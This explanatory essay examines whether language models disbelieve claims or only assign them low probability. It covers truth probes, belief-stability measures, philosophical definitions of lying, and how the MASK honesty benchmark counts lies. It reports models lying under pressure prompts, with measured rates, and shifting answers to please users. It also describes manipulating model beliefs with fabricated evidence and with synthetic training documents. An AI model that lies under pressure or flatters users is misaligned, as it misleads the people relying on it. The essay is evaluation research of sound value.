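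The feature also influences behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened it in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown people and things. Strengthening it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the matching feature for familiar names could make the model invent details about a player who does not exist. The effects were smaller in two larger models.

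A "neither" classifier that relied on this feature would detect the absence of any attitude rather than suspended judgment. Someone who has read two conflicting websites about a restaurant's opening hours might suspend judgment about the hours even though they know the restaurant well. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements stand in for things a model does not know, and that researchers still need to check them against more natural examples.

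A follow-up study, *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025), varied familiarity directly by adding statements about well-known fictions to the three datasets, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Neither Bikini Bottom nor an invented city exists, but the models have probably read a lot about Bikini Bottom.

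In the prompting experiment, 21 open models classified true statements as true, false or neither. Dies and colleagues then put 100 fictional or invented statements in front of the question and asked again. They counted a retraction whenever a model stopped classifying a statement as true. For statements about cities, the median retraction rate was 51% after invented statements whose names imitated the spelling of real names, and 53% when the names imitated fictional ones. After fictional statements it was 27%, or 17% if the statements were all correct within their stories. For word meanings, the corresponding rates were 49% and 67% after invented statements, and 34% and 29% after fictional ones.

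Unfamiliar material therefore changed the models' answers more than familiar fiction did. But the retraction rate combines two outcomes that a study of disbelief must separate. A model that moves from "true" to "false" now denies the claim, while one that moves from "true" to "neither true nor false" has only stopped affirming it. Neither move necessarily reflects a changed view about the world, since a model that has just read a hundred made-up statements may treat the next one as made up too.

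Dies and colleagues also ran a version with probes. Instead of changing the prompt, they relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe. Retractions stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Only the probe's boundary moved in this experiment, while the models and their activations stayed the same, so these low rates don't show that the models' internal representations of truth are more stable than their answers.

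### From three classes to stable beliefs

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, take the step from classes to attitudes. If a probe's most probable class for a statement is true, they count the model as believing it. They count "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspension. They then measure how well each belief holds up alongside the model's other attitudes, which turns the all-or-nothing condition in Leitgeb's theory into a fraction:

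**stability of p = (number of statements x for which P(p given x) > t) / (number of statements x)**

Here x stands for each of the other test statements that the model does not disbelieve, and t is the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gave to any statement it classed as a belief. If x stands for 1,000 statements, and the probability of "Oslo is in Norway" stays above t given 880 of them, the stability of that belief is 0.88. To estimate P(p given x), the researchers ran sentences of the form "Given x, p" through the model and applied a second probe, trained on such sentences.

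They tested 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Beliefs about cities were the most stable, with a median score of 0.88 across models, compared with 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for medicines. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability, with medians of 46% for cities, 47% for word meanings and 39% for medicines. At least some of the rest was systematic, because claims that were unusually fragile in one model tended to be fragile in others. That agreement could come partly from the statements and the probing method, which were the same for all the models.

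To see whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability scores. They asked each model whether the claims were true, then challenged its answers three times as a user who disagreed. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The median differences were small, between 0.011 and 0.026 in probability. The 95% confidence interval was wholly above zero in only 11 combinations and wholly below zero in one. Movement includes cases where a model grew more confident under challenge.

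The score is harder to interpret than its formula suggests. To train the second probe, the researchers labelled "Given x, p" as true whenever p was true and x was either true or neither true nor false, even if x had nothing to do with p. If the probe had learned those labels perfectly and classified every x correctly, every true belief would have had a stability of 1. A lower score therefore means that adding a sentence before the claim changed the probe's reading, which can happen for reasons unrelated to evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) found that truth probes in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters often shifted after irrelevant sentences, and even after strings of random characters.

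The formula uses disbelief only to remove statements from the list of x, so no score measures how stable a disbelief is. The score for every belief also depends on whether the probe classifies statements about invented cities as suspended or disbelieved, since only the suspended ones stay on the list. If unfamiliar names disturb the probe's readings as they disturb the models' answers, the statements about invented cities may cause some of the measured instability.

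### What the labels build in

These three studies are not independent, because they share an author, Eliassi-Rad, and the core datasets. In all three, the researchers also supplied the labels that defined the probe's classes. A probe trained to sort statements into three classes will do so regardless of the model's internal states.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise this problem against earlier work. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false according to the map, but a model whose training data never mentioned Bissau has no grounds to reject it. But their own training labels for true and false statements also come from reference works, so the model may have no view on some statements in the "false" class. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad use the probe's prediction rather than the label, which at least lets a false statement count as a belief. They describe the resulting probabilities as estimates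 of support, not as direct observations of a credence.

The dataset also labels the negation of every false claim about a real city as true. The formula no longer assumes that P(p) = 1 − P(not-p), but the probe learns much the same thing from these labels. If a model rejected both "Brita was brave" and "Brita was not brave", as Smart's character Hank does, a probe trained this way would have no class for that combination and would have learned to avoid it. Such a probe cannot fairly test whether disbelief differs from belief in the negation.

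Differences in wording can create internal states that look like attitudes. *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly a model's inner layers favoured words of refutation or of hedging. When a weak source contradicted an authoritative one, the refutation signal was roughly 2,000 to 50,000 times as strong as it was for plain facts. When a user stated a false belief, hedging dominated in all 20 cases. But the prompts about conflicting sources ended in "the claim that X is", which is naturally completed by a verdict such as "false", while the prompts about beliefs ended in "the answer to whether X is", which is naturally completed by "depends". Poulis and colleagues also found that telling a model to assess whether a statement is correct changes the direction a probe finds.

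A model's internal states may clearly separate false statements from true ones without amounting to disbelief. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text in which true statements tended to appear near other true statements. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false, because this helped it predict what came next. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a representation that serves only prediction is not yet a belief, and by the same reasoning it is not yet a disbelief.

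A direction can also predict truth without having much influence on the model's answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found some directions in Llama-3.3-70B that separated true from false across many subjects and others that worked for only one. Pushing the model along the subject-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers, but pushing it along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. One of the main reasons to want a probe is to detect when a model says "no" without meaning it, but probes trained on ordinary truths did barely better than chance at detecting when the model had changed its answer to please a user.

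The studies also cover a limited range of models. The Trilemma study tests models only up to 14 billion parameters, and the 12 models in the stability study all came out between February 2024 and March 2025. Researchers outside the companies cannot read the activations of closed frontier models, so nobody has published a comparable three-way test on them.

### Evidence that would count for more

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like representation should be accurate where we expect the model to know the answer, coherent across related claims, uniform across topics, and used by the model to produce its output. Disbelief needs its own version of each of these four standards, and we should choose test statements that distinguish it from similar states.

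| Test statement | State to expect | Confusion it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | Disbelief | None (this is the reference case) |
| The number of stars in the Milky Way is even. | Suspension | Lack of evidence with unfamiliarity |
| The restaurant is open tonight (after two sources that conflict). | Suspension | Conflicting evidence with refutation |
| Ticket 417 will win (in a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets). | Suspension, on the view that the draw is still open | Low credence with disbelief |
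| Veldrasund is in Norway. | No attitude | An unknown name with suspension |

Herrmann and Levinstein use the statement about stars as an example of a claim that no model could reasonably believe or disbelieve. It contains only familiar words, so if a "neither" classifier trained on invented cities also picked it out, the classifier would be detecting more than strange names. The lottery ticket is the hardest case. If the model gave the Sydney and lottery claims each a probability of about 0.001, but a "false" signal was strong for Sydney and weak for the ticket, that would be the best internal evidence so far that disbelief is more than low credence.

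Researchers should label claims using the model's verdicts under several wordings and its choices in tasks where the claim matters, rather than reference works. Claims the model gets wrong are the most useful, because they show whether a probe detects disbelief or actual falsehood. If the model confidently rejects a true statement, a probe for disbelief should respond as it does to the claim about Sydney, while a probe for falsehood should not.

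Testing Smart's view requires separate interventions on a model's rejection of a claim and its acceptance of the claim's negation. Suppose researchers strengthened the "false" signal for "The Tarn Bridge has reopened". The model should then deny the claim and plan a route that avoids the bridge, without becoming less accurate about unrelated matters. Researchers would also have to check whether the model had come to accept that the bridge was still closed. They would then strengthen that acceptance directly and check whether the model rejected the claim that the bridge had reopened. If the rejection and the acceptance always changed together, the simplest explanation would be that disbelief is belief in the negation. If researchers could reliably change one without changing the other, in several large models and under different wordings, that would be the first direct evidence for Smart's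 view that disbelief is a distinct attitude.

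## Using disbelief in evaluations of honesty and of changed beliefs

An honesty evaluation compares what a model says with what it believes, so the evaluator has to decide what to do about claims that the model neither believes nor disbelieves. Suppose a travel company's chatbot tells a customer that the Tarn Bridge has reopened when it is closed. The model may have disbelieved the claim, left the question open, or known nothing about the bridge. The customer wastes a journey in all three cases, but on many accounts the chatbot lied only in the first.

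### What counts as a lie

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition, on which a person lies if she tells someone something she believes to be false and intends them to believe it. Some philosophers drop the requirement that she intend to be believed. A frightened witness who gives false testimony to protect himself from the defendant seems to be lying even if he doesn't want anyone to believe him. Fallis, in *Lying as a violation of Grice's first maxim of quality*, restates a definition from 2009 that includes this case, on which you lie if you say what you believe to be false while believing that a norm against doing so is in effect. Both definitions require the speaker to believe that the statement is false.

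Thomas Carson's definition of lying requires less. Arico and Fallis, in *Lies, damned lies, and statistics*, summarise it as warranting (roughly, vouching for) the truth of something you do not believe. Seana Shiffrin likewise holds that someone who is agnostic about a claim lies if they assert it without qualification. On this view, the chatbot lied in all three cases.

In *Lying and Certainty*, Marsili finds the traditional condition too narrow and Carson's too broad. A political leader who announces that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, while thinking that it probably does not, is intuitively lying even though he is not certain that his statement is false. Carson also has a stricter version, which requires the speaker to believe the statement false or probably false, but it arguably doesn't cover a leader who is only 60% confident that there are no weapons. Marsili thinks Carson's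 broader condition wrongly counts a politician as lying when he says whatever is convenient and has no opinion about its truth, which is bullshitting in Harry Frankfurt's sense. He proposes that a liar must be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.

Suppose a lottery seller tells a customer "This ticket will win", knowing that it is one of 1,000. If she regards the draw as open, and a low credence is not enough for disbelief, then she does not believe that her statement is false. In that case the traditional definition does not count her as lying, which is hard to accept. Marsili's condition does count her as lying, because she is 99.9% confident that the ticket will lose, whether or not she disbelieves that it will win.

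Marsili also offers a version that compares the speaker's confidence in the claim with her confidence in its negation, to avoid assuming that every belief is a probability. This version is useful for language models, whose two confidence figures often don't sum to one. Suppose a model reports 0.55 for a claim and 0.65 for its negation, and then asserts the claim. A researcher who has only the first figure will judge the assertion sincere and miss that the model was more confident in the negation.

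Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, looks at the listener instead. A speaker lies only if she expects that a listener who trusts her will end up with a less accurate credence. Krauss does not commit to one measure of accuracy, but the Brier score for a single claim makes the arithmetic easy. If the speaker's credence in what she asserts is c, and the listener moves from an old credence o to a new one n, the damage she should expect is

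**(n − c)² − (o − c)²**

In one of Krauss's cases, a speaker with a credence of 0.51 in a claim asserts it to someone whose credence then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected damage is 0.29² − 0.01², or about 0.08. For a speaker with a credence of 0.05, it would be 0.75² − 0.45², or 0.36. Krauss thinks the second speaker is more to blame, but both meet the condition, even though the first thinks the claim slightly more likely to be true than false.

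Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, replies to Krauss with counterexamples. If I am certain that a claim is true and tell you it is false, I am lying, even if you were already certain that it is false and my words cannot make you any less accurate. Krauss's condition does not count this as a lie, though it would if you had been only 90% certain that the claim is false. The condition also fits some honest assertions. Suppose two friends both have a credence of 0.8 in a claim, and one asserts it, expecting the other to become slightly more confident. Given her own credence, she expects this to make her friend slightly less accurate, although she is telling the truth as she sees it.

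In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili accepts these objections and suggests that Krauss's measure is better for judging how badly a speaker deceives than whether she lies. *Gradual Lies* (2026) adds that bald-faced lies, which fool nobody, don't leave the audience worse off, and offers a graded account that includes them. Krauss had tried to stay neutral about such lies by asking only what would happen if the listener trusted the speaker.

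The verdicts on a model that asserts a claim are as follows, assuming that it meets any other conditions for lying.

| What the definition requires | Model disbelieves the claim | Model suspends judgment | Model has no attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing the claim false (traditional, Fallis) | Lie | No lie | No lie |
| Not believing the claim true (Carson) | Lie | Lie | Lie |
| More confidence in its falsity than in its truth (Marsili) | Lie | Lie only if it leans towards "no" | No lie |
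| Expecting a trusting listener to become less accurate (Krauss; necessary only) | Usually met | Often met | No answer, since there is no credence to calculate with |

The first column leaves out one complication. If Smart is right that people can reject a claim without believing its negation, some of them can assert what they reject without lying in the traditional sense. Suppose Hank, who thinks that "Brita was brave" is neither true nor false, tells her family that she was brave. He disbelieves what he says but does not believe it to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia has a similar case in which a childless beggar says that all his children need medical attention. If he thinks the statement is neither true nor false, he is not lying on the traditional definition, even if he wants to deceive. Both men are lying on Carson's definition.

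### How MASK counts lies

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) turns a definition close to the traditional one into a test with 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. The test is meant to separate honesty from accuracy, because many earlier "honesty" benchmarks mostly rewarded models for knowing more.

One example is the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). A pressure prompt might ask the model to write a statement as press officer to a politician who boasts of having nearly abolished poverty. The evaluators also ask the model about the poverty rate three times in neutral prompts. For claims with only two possible values, such as this one, they add two indirect questions about related details to check that the model's answers are consistent.

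A second language model acts as judge, reading each reply and recording which value of the claim the reply commits to. "All scientific evidence indicates" commits the speaker, while "some people say" does not. A program, rather than the judge, then compares the recorded values and counts a lie if the statement under pressure differs from the model's stable neutral answer. It does not count evasions under pressure as lies. If the model's neutral answers were inconsistent or showed no knowledge, the case is labelled "no belief" and is not counted as a lie either. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and found that the automatic verdicts agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

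The traditional definition of lying also requires an intention to deceive, which MASK builds into the prompts and does not test separately. Ren and colleagues left out obviously fictional settings and used situations such as press statements and grant proposals, where a false answer could mislead someone. A sceptic could still say that the model was playing a part and did not think it was expected to be sincere. To check, they took GPT-4o out of its role after it had made its statements and asked whether what it had said was true. Its answers matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the cases labelled as honest or as lies. This is fairly good evidence that the model could recognise the statements as false, but weaker evidence of what it was trying to do.

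The "no belief" category is the best part of the design for studying disbelief, but also the least developed. It avoids counting a model as lying about things it has no view on. But it groups together models that suspend judgment, models that have never encountered the matter, and models that give a different answer each time. The main results also combine "no belief" with evasion and refusal in a single share.

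In the 2025 results, Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. GPT-4o was explicitly honest on 21.8%, which leaves about a third for evasion, refusal and no belief. Although these models are now outdated, the results for the smallest ones still show why this third category matters. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters had the lowest lying rate in the study, 13.1%, and therefore the highest honesty score, which is one minus the lying rate. But it was explicitly honest on only 13.9% of the examples and accurate on 23.0%. When it either lied or was honest, it lied about 49% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

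Ren and colleagues anticipated this worry. In their main analysis, they found that models trained with more computing power lied more, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and the honesty score. When they left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the correlation weakened but stayed negative.

An evaluator who forced every neutral answer into "true" or "false" could not make that correction. Suppose prompts push a model to assert 100 false claims. When asked neutrally, the model consistently calls 50 of them false and 20 true, and shows no belief about the other 30. Under pressure, it asserts 30 of the claims it called false, denies 10 and evades 10. It asserts all 20 that it called true. Of the 30 on which it has no belief, it asserts 24 and evades the other 6.

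| Treatment of the 30 "no belief" claims | Lies | Honest | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept apart, as in MASK | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| All forced into "false" | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| All forced into "true" | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| Left out, so that 70 claims remain | 43% | 43% | 14% |

The model behaved the same way throughout, but its measured lying rate ranges from 30% to 54%. Forcing the answers into "false" is the more likely mistake, since models tend to answer "no" to claims they have no grounds to accept. Carson's definition also gives 54%, because the model vouched for 24 claims that it did not believe. An evaluator who accepts that definition should report those 24 claims separately and defend calling them lies. This is more informative than reaching the same total through a forced choice.

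*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) identifies a direction in a model's internal activations that separates honest from dishonest replies, and steers the model along it as it writes. The paper reports that this significantly raised MASK scores. To interpret such a gain, we need to know what the model now does where it used to lie. If it states what it believes, it has become more honest. But the lying rate also drops, without any more honest statements, if the model now evades or if steering has made its neutral answers less consistent, so that more claims are classed as "no belief".

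### Lost disbelief and gained belief

Ren and colleagues left phrases like "new evidence suggests" out of their pressure prompts, because a model whose belief has changed is not lying when it states the new belief. Other evaluations try to change the model's beliefs. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on false claims backed by fabricated evidence, counting one model as two because it was tested with and without its reasoning mode.

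Their framework, MisBelief, starts from genuine news articles. GPT-4.1 wrote false claims at three levels of difficulty, from plain contradictions of known facts to subtle distortions of an article. It then drafted the evidence as a planner, checked it for conflicts with common knowledge as a reviewer, and rewrote it to remove those conflicts as a refiner. This produced 4,800 cases. The models rated each claim from 1 ("strongly disbelieve") to 5 ("strongly believe"), because Wan and colleagues thought a choice between real and fake would miss gradual changes.

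GPT-5 gave the hardest claims an average rating of 1.94 without evidence and 3.91 with evidence that had been through three rounds of refinement. For the easiest claims, the average rose from 1.19 to 2.86. Wan and colleagues report an average increase of 93.0% across models, but that percentage depends on how the scale is numbered. Qwen2.5-32B's average on the hardest claims rose from 1.90 to 3.69, an increase of 94%. If the same five answers were numbered 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, it would have risen from 0.90 to 2.69, an increase of about 200%.

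A larger difficulty is that the scale records both giving up a disbelief and acquiring a belief as a higher score. GPT-5's average of 2.86 for the easiest claims, just below the midpoint, could mean that the model became undecided about most of them, or that it kept rejecting some and came to believe others. If 100 claims all move from 1 to 3, the average rises by two points, as it does if 50 stay at 1 and 50 move to 5. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs at least the number of claims at each point on the scale.

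Even the full distribution leaves some doubt about individual claims. A model may not have disbelieved a claim at first, particularly if it was one of the hardest, which follow a real article closely but subtly shift its logic or leave out key context. A model that has not read the article has little reason to reject such a claim and may give it a low rating because nothing supports it. The middle of the scale is also ambiguous, since it can express conflicting evidence or none. The models were rating how credible each claim was given the accompanying evidence, so a model could give a high rating because the evidence made a good case, without believing the claim. Human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible, so some increase in the ratings was reasonable given that evidence.

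Asking separately about support for a claim and support against it would help. Suppose a model starts with support of 0.05 for a claim and 0.90 against. If new material only discredits the model's old sources, these values might move to 0.05 and 0.15. If the material makes an equally strong case for the claim, they might move to 0.45 and 0.45. Splitting the uncommitted part evenly between the two sides gives a probability of about 0.5 in both cases. Each time, the model has lost its disbelief without gaining a belief. But it would need a trustworthy source in the first case and a reason to distrust the new evidence in the second. The evaluator should also ask for a verdict before and after the model sees the material, with "open" and "no information" among the options, and ask separately how good the evidence is and whether the claim is true.

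Wan and colleagues also tested whether fabricated evidence changed the advice models gave, using 800 requests such as whether the user needed to get vaccinated. It changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions and 37.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's, often from waiting for confirmation to acting at once. This is more worrying than a change of rating, but a model's advice can change once it stops disbelieving a claim, even if it doesn't yet believe it. Someone who used to reject a rumour that the tap water is contaminated, and is now unsure, may sensibly buy bottled water.

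The same ambiguity affects the remedy. Wan and colleagues had another model infer what the evidence was meant to achieve and put a warning before it. With GPT-4.1 writing the warnings, GPT-5's average for the hardest claims fell from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the original 1.94. The warning may have left the model undecided about claims it used to reject. That would be enough for a system that passes doubtful claims to a human, but not for one that has to tell users that a rumour is false.

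Developers can also try to implant a false claim by training a model on synthetic documents, such as news reports and encyclopaedia entries, that take the claim for granted. Unlike evidence in a prompt, the effects of training carry over to later chats. Suppose that after training on a thousand documents about the reopening of the Tarn Bridge, a model raises its probability that the bridge has reopened from 0.05 to 0.60. It may have come to believe the claim weakly, or stopped rejecting it, or learned only that many documents contain it.

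The evaluator can ask about the opposite claim in a separate chat. If the model still gives 0.90 to "The Tarn Bridge is closed", the training has added a new answer without removing the old one, and the wording of the question may determine which one the model gives. The evaluator can then ask for a driving route across the river. The evaluator can also tell the model that someone may have planted false reports about local roads, then ask again. A model that drops the claim at once was probably repeating a report it had no independent reason to trust, whereas one that defends it with further details has absorbed it more deeply.

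### Does a stated rejection guide action?

The route question checks one answer against one choice. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a general test of whether a model's stated probabilities fit its decisions. They gave patient descriptions to four versions of language models. In separate chats, they asked for the probability that the patient had a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children, with 200 cases each and five repetitions.

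One test checks whether a model's stated probability reflects all the information it used to decide. If, among patients given a 0.2 probability of being ill, those the model diagnosed turn out to be ill more often than those it ruled out, its decisions drew on information missing from that probability. All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, mostly by small margins. Using the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Some of the information may be lost simply because models tend to state a few round numbers.

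The other test is whether decisions move in the right direction as the probability rises. Yamin and colleagues looked for a consistent set of values under which higher probabilities went with choices that are better for sick patients, without assuming how bad a missed diagnosis or a false alarm is. The pattern was clearly present in 9 of the 16 combinations and possible but not established in 6. In the remaining one, Llama 4 Scout on fever, the decisions moved the wrong way.

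A model that passes both tests behaves like some roughly rational agent with the stated beliefs. This does not prove that the model has those beliefs, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. Even a model that picks its probabilities and its decisions at random will pass the first test, because its decisions carry no information about the patients.

Ruling a condition out looks like acting on disbelief, and deferring looks like acting on suspended judgment. The match is loose, because the seriousness of a mistake affects deferring just as it affects abstaining. But the design could test whether a stated rejection differs in practice from a low probability. A researcher would ask for a verdict in a third chat, then compare cases to which the model gave the same probability, say 0.05. If the model ruled the condition out much more often where its verdict was "false"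 than where it was "open", the verdict would predict its actions in a way the probability does not. If its decisions were the same for both groups, the distinction would make no practical difference in that task. The test would need finely graded probabilities, since the model may consider the condition more likely in one patient than in another even when it gives both "0.05".

### A record for four claims

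The following table uses invented figures for one model. The verdict is the model's answer to a question with five options. The model gave the probabilities of each claim and of its exact opposite in separate chats. The next column shows the share of 20 freely worded answers that neither affirmed nor denied the claim. The last column shows the probability the model gave the claim when asked again, after the researcher told it that a newspaper had reported the claim as true.

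| Claim | Verdict | Probability of claim | Probability of opposite | Answers without a verdict | Probability of claim after challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0% | 0.01 |
| The Tarn Bridge has reopened | False | 0.05 | 0.94 | 5% | 0.60 |
| Ticket 417 of 1,000 will win tomorrow | Open | 0.001 | 0.999 | 45% | 0.001 |
| Veldrasund is in Norway | No information | 0.05 | 0.35 | 90% | 0.70 |

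All four claims have a probability of 0.05 or less, and the ticket claim has the lowest, although the model does not reject it. The challenge column would not have shown this, because no newspaper can know tomorrow's winner and so the probability rightly does not change. The column does distinguish Sydney from the bridge. The model disbelieves both claims, but a single report is enough to reverse its view of the bridge. The Veldrasund claim has the same probability as the bridge claim, and the challenge changes it in much the same way, but the model gives its opposite only 0.35 and rarely answers yes or no when it is free to say something else.

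If the model asserted all four claims under pressure, an evaluator using the traditional definition should count the claims about Sydney and the bridge as lies, and the one about the ticket only if they treat a very low credence as disbelief. Marsili's condition includes the ticket either way. It would also include Veldrasund if the evaluator took 0.05 and 0.35 at face value, but the verdict suggests that the model made up both figures on request, and Marsili does not count speakers without an opinion as liars. Only Carson's definition clearly includes all four. An evaluator who recorded only the first probability could not tell these counts apart and would probably report four lies.

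A probability alone is enough for several other purposes. An evaluator can score forecasts against what later happens using only the forecasts, and can test whether fabricated evidence influences a model at all by asking for a probability before and after showing the model the evidence. A probability is also enough for Marsili's count of lies if the evaluator has already checked that the model has a view on the subject and that its probabilities for claims and their opposites sum to about one. The evaluator needs the verdict as well for MASK's count, or to find out whether a model that used to reject a rumour now believes it.
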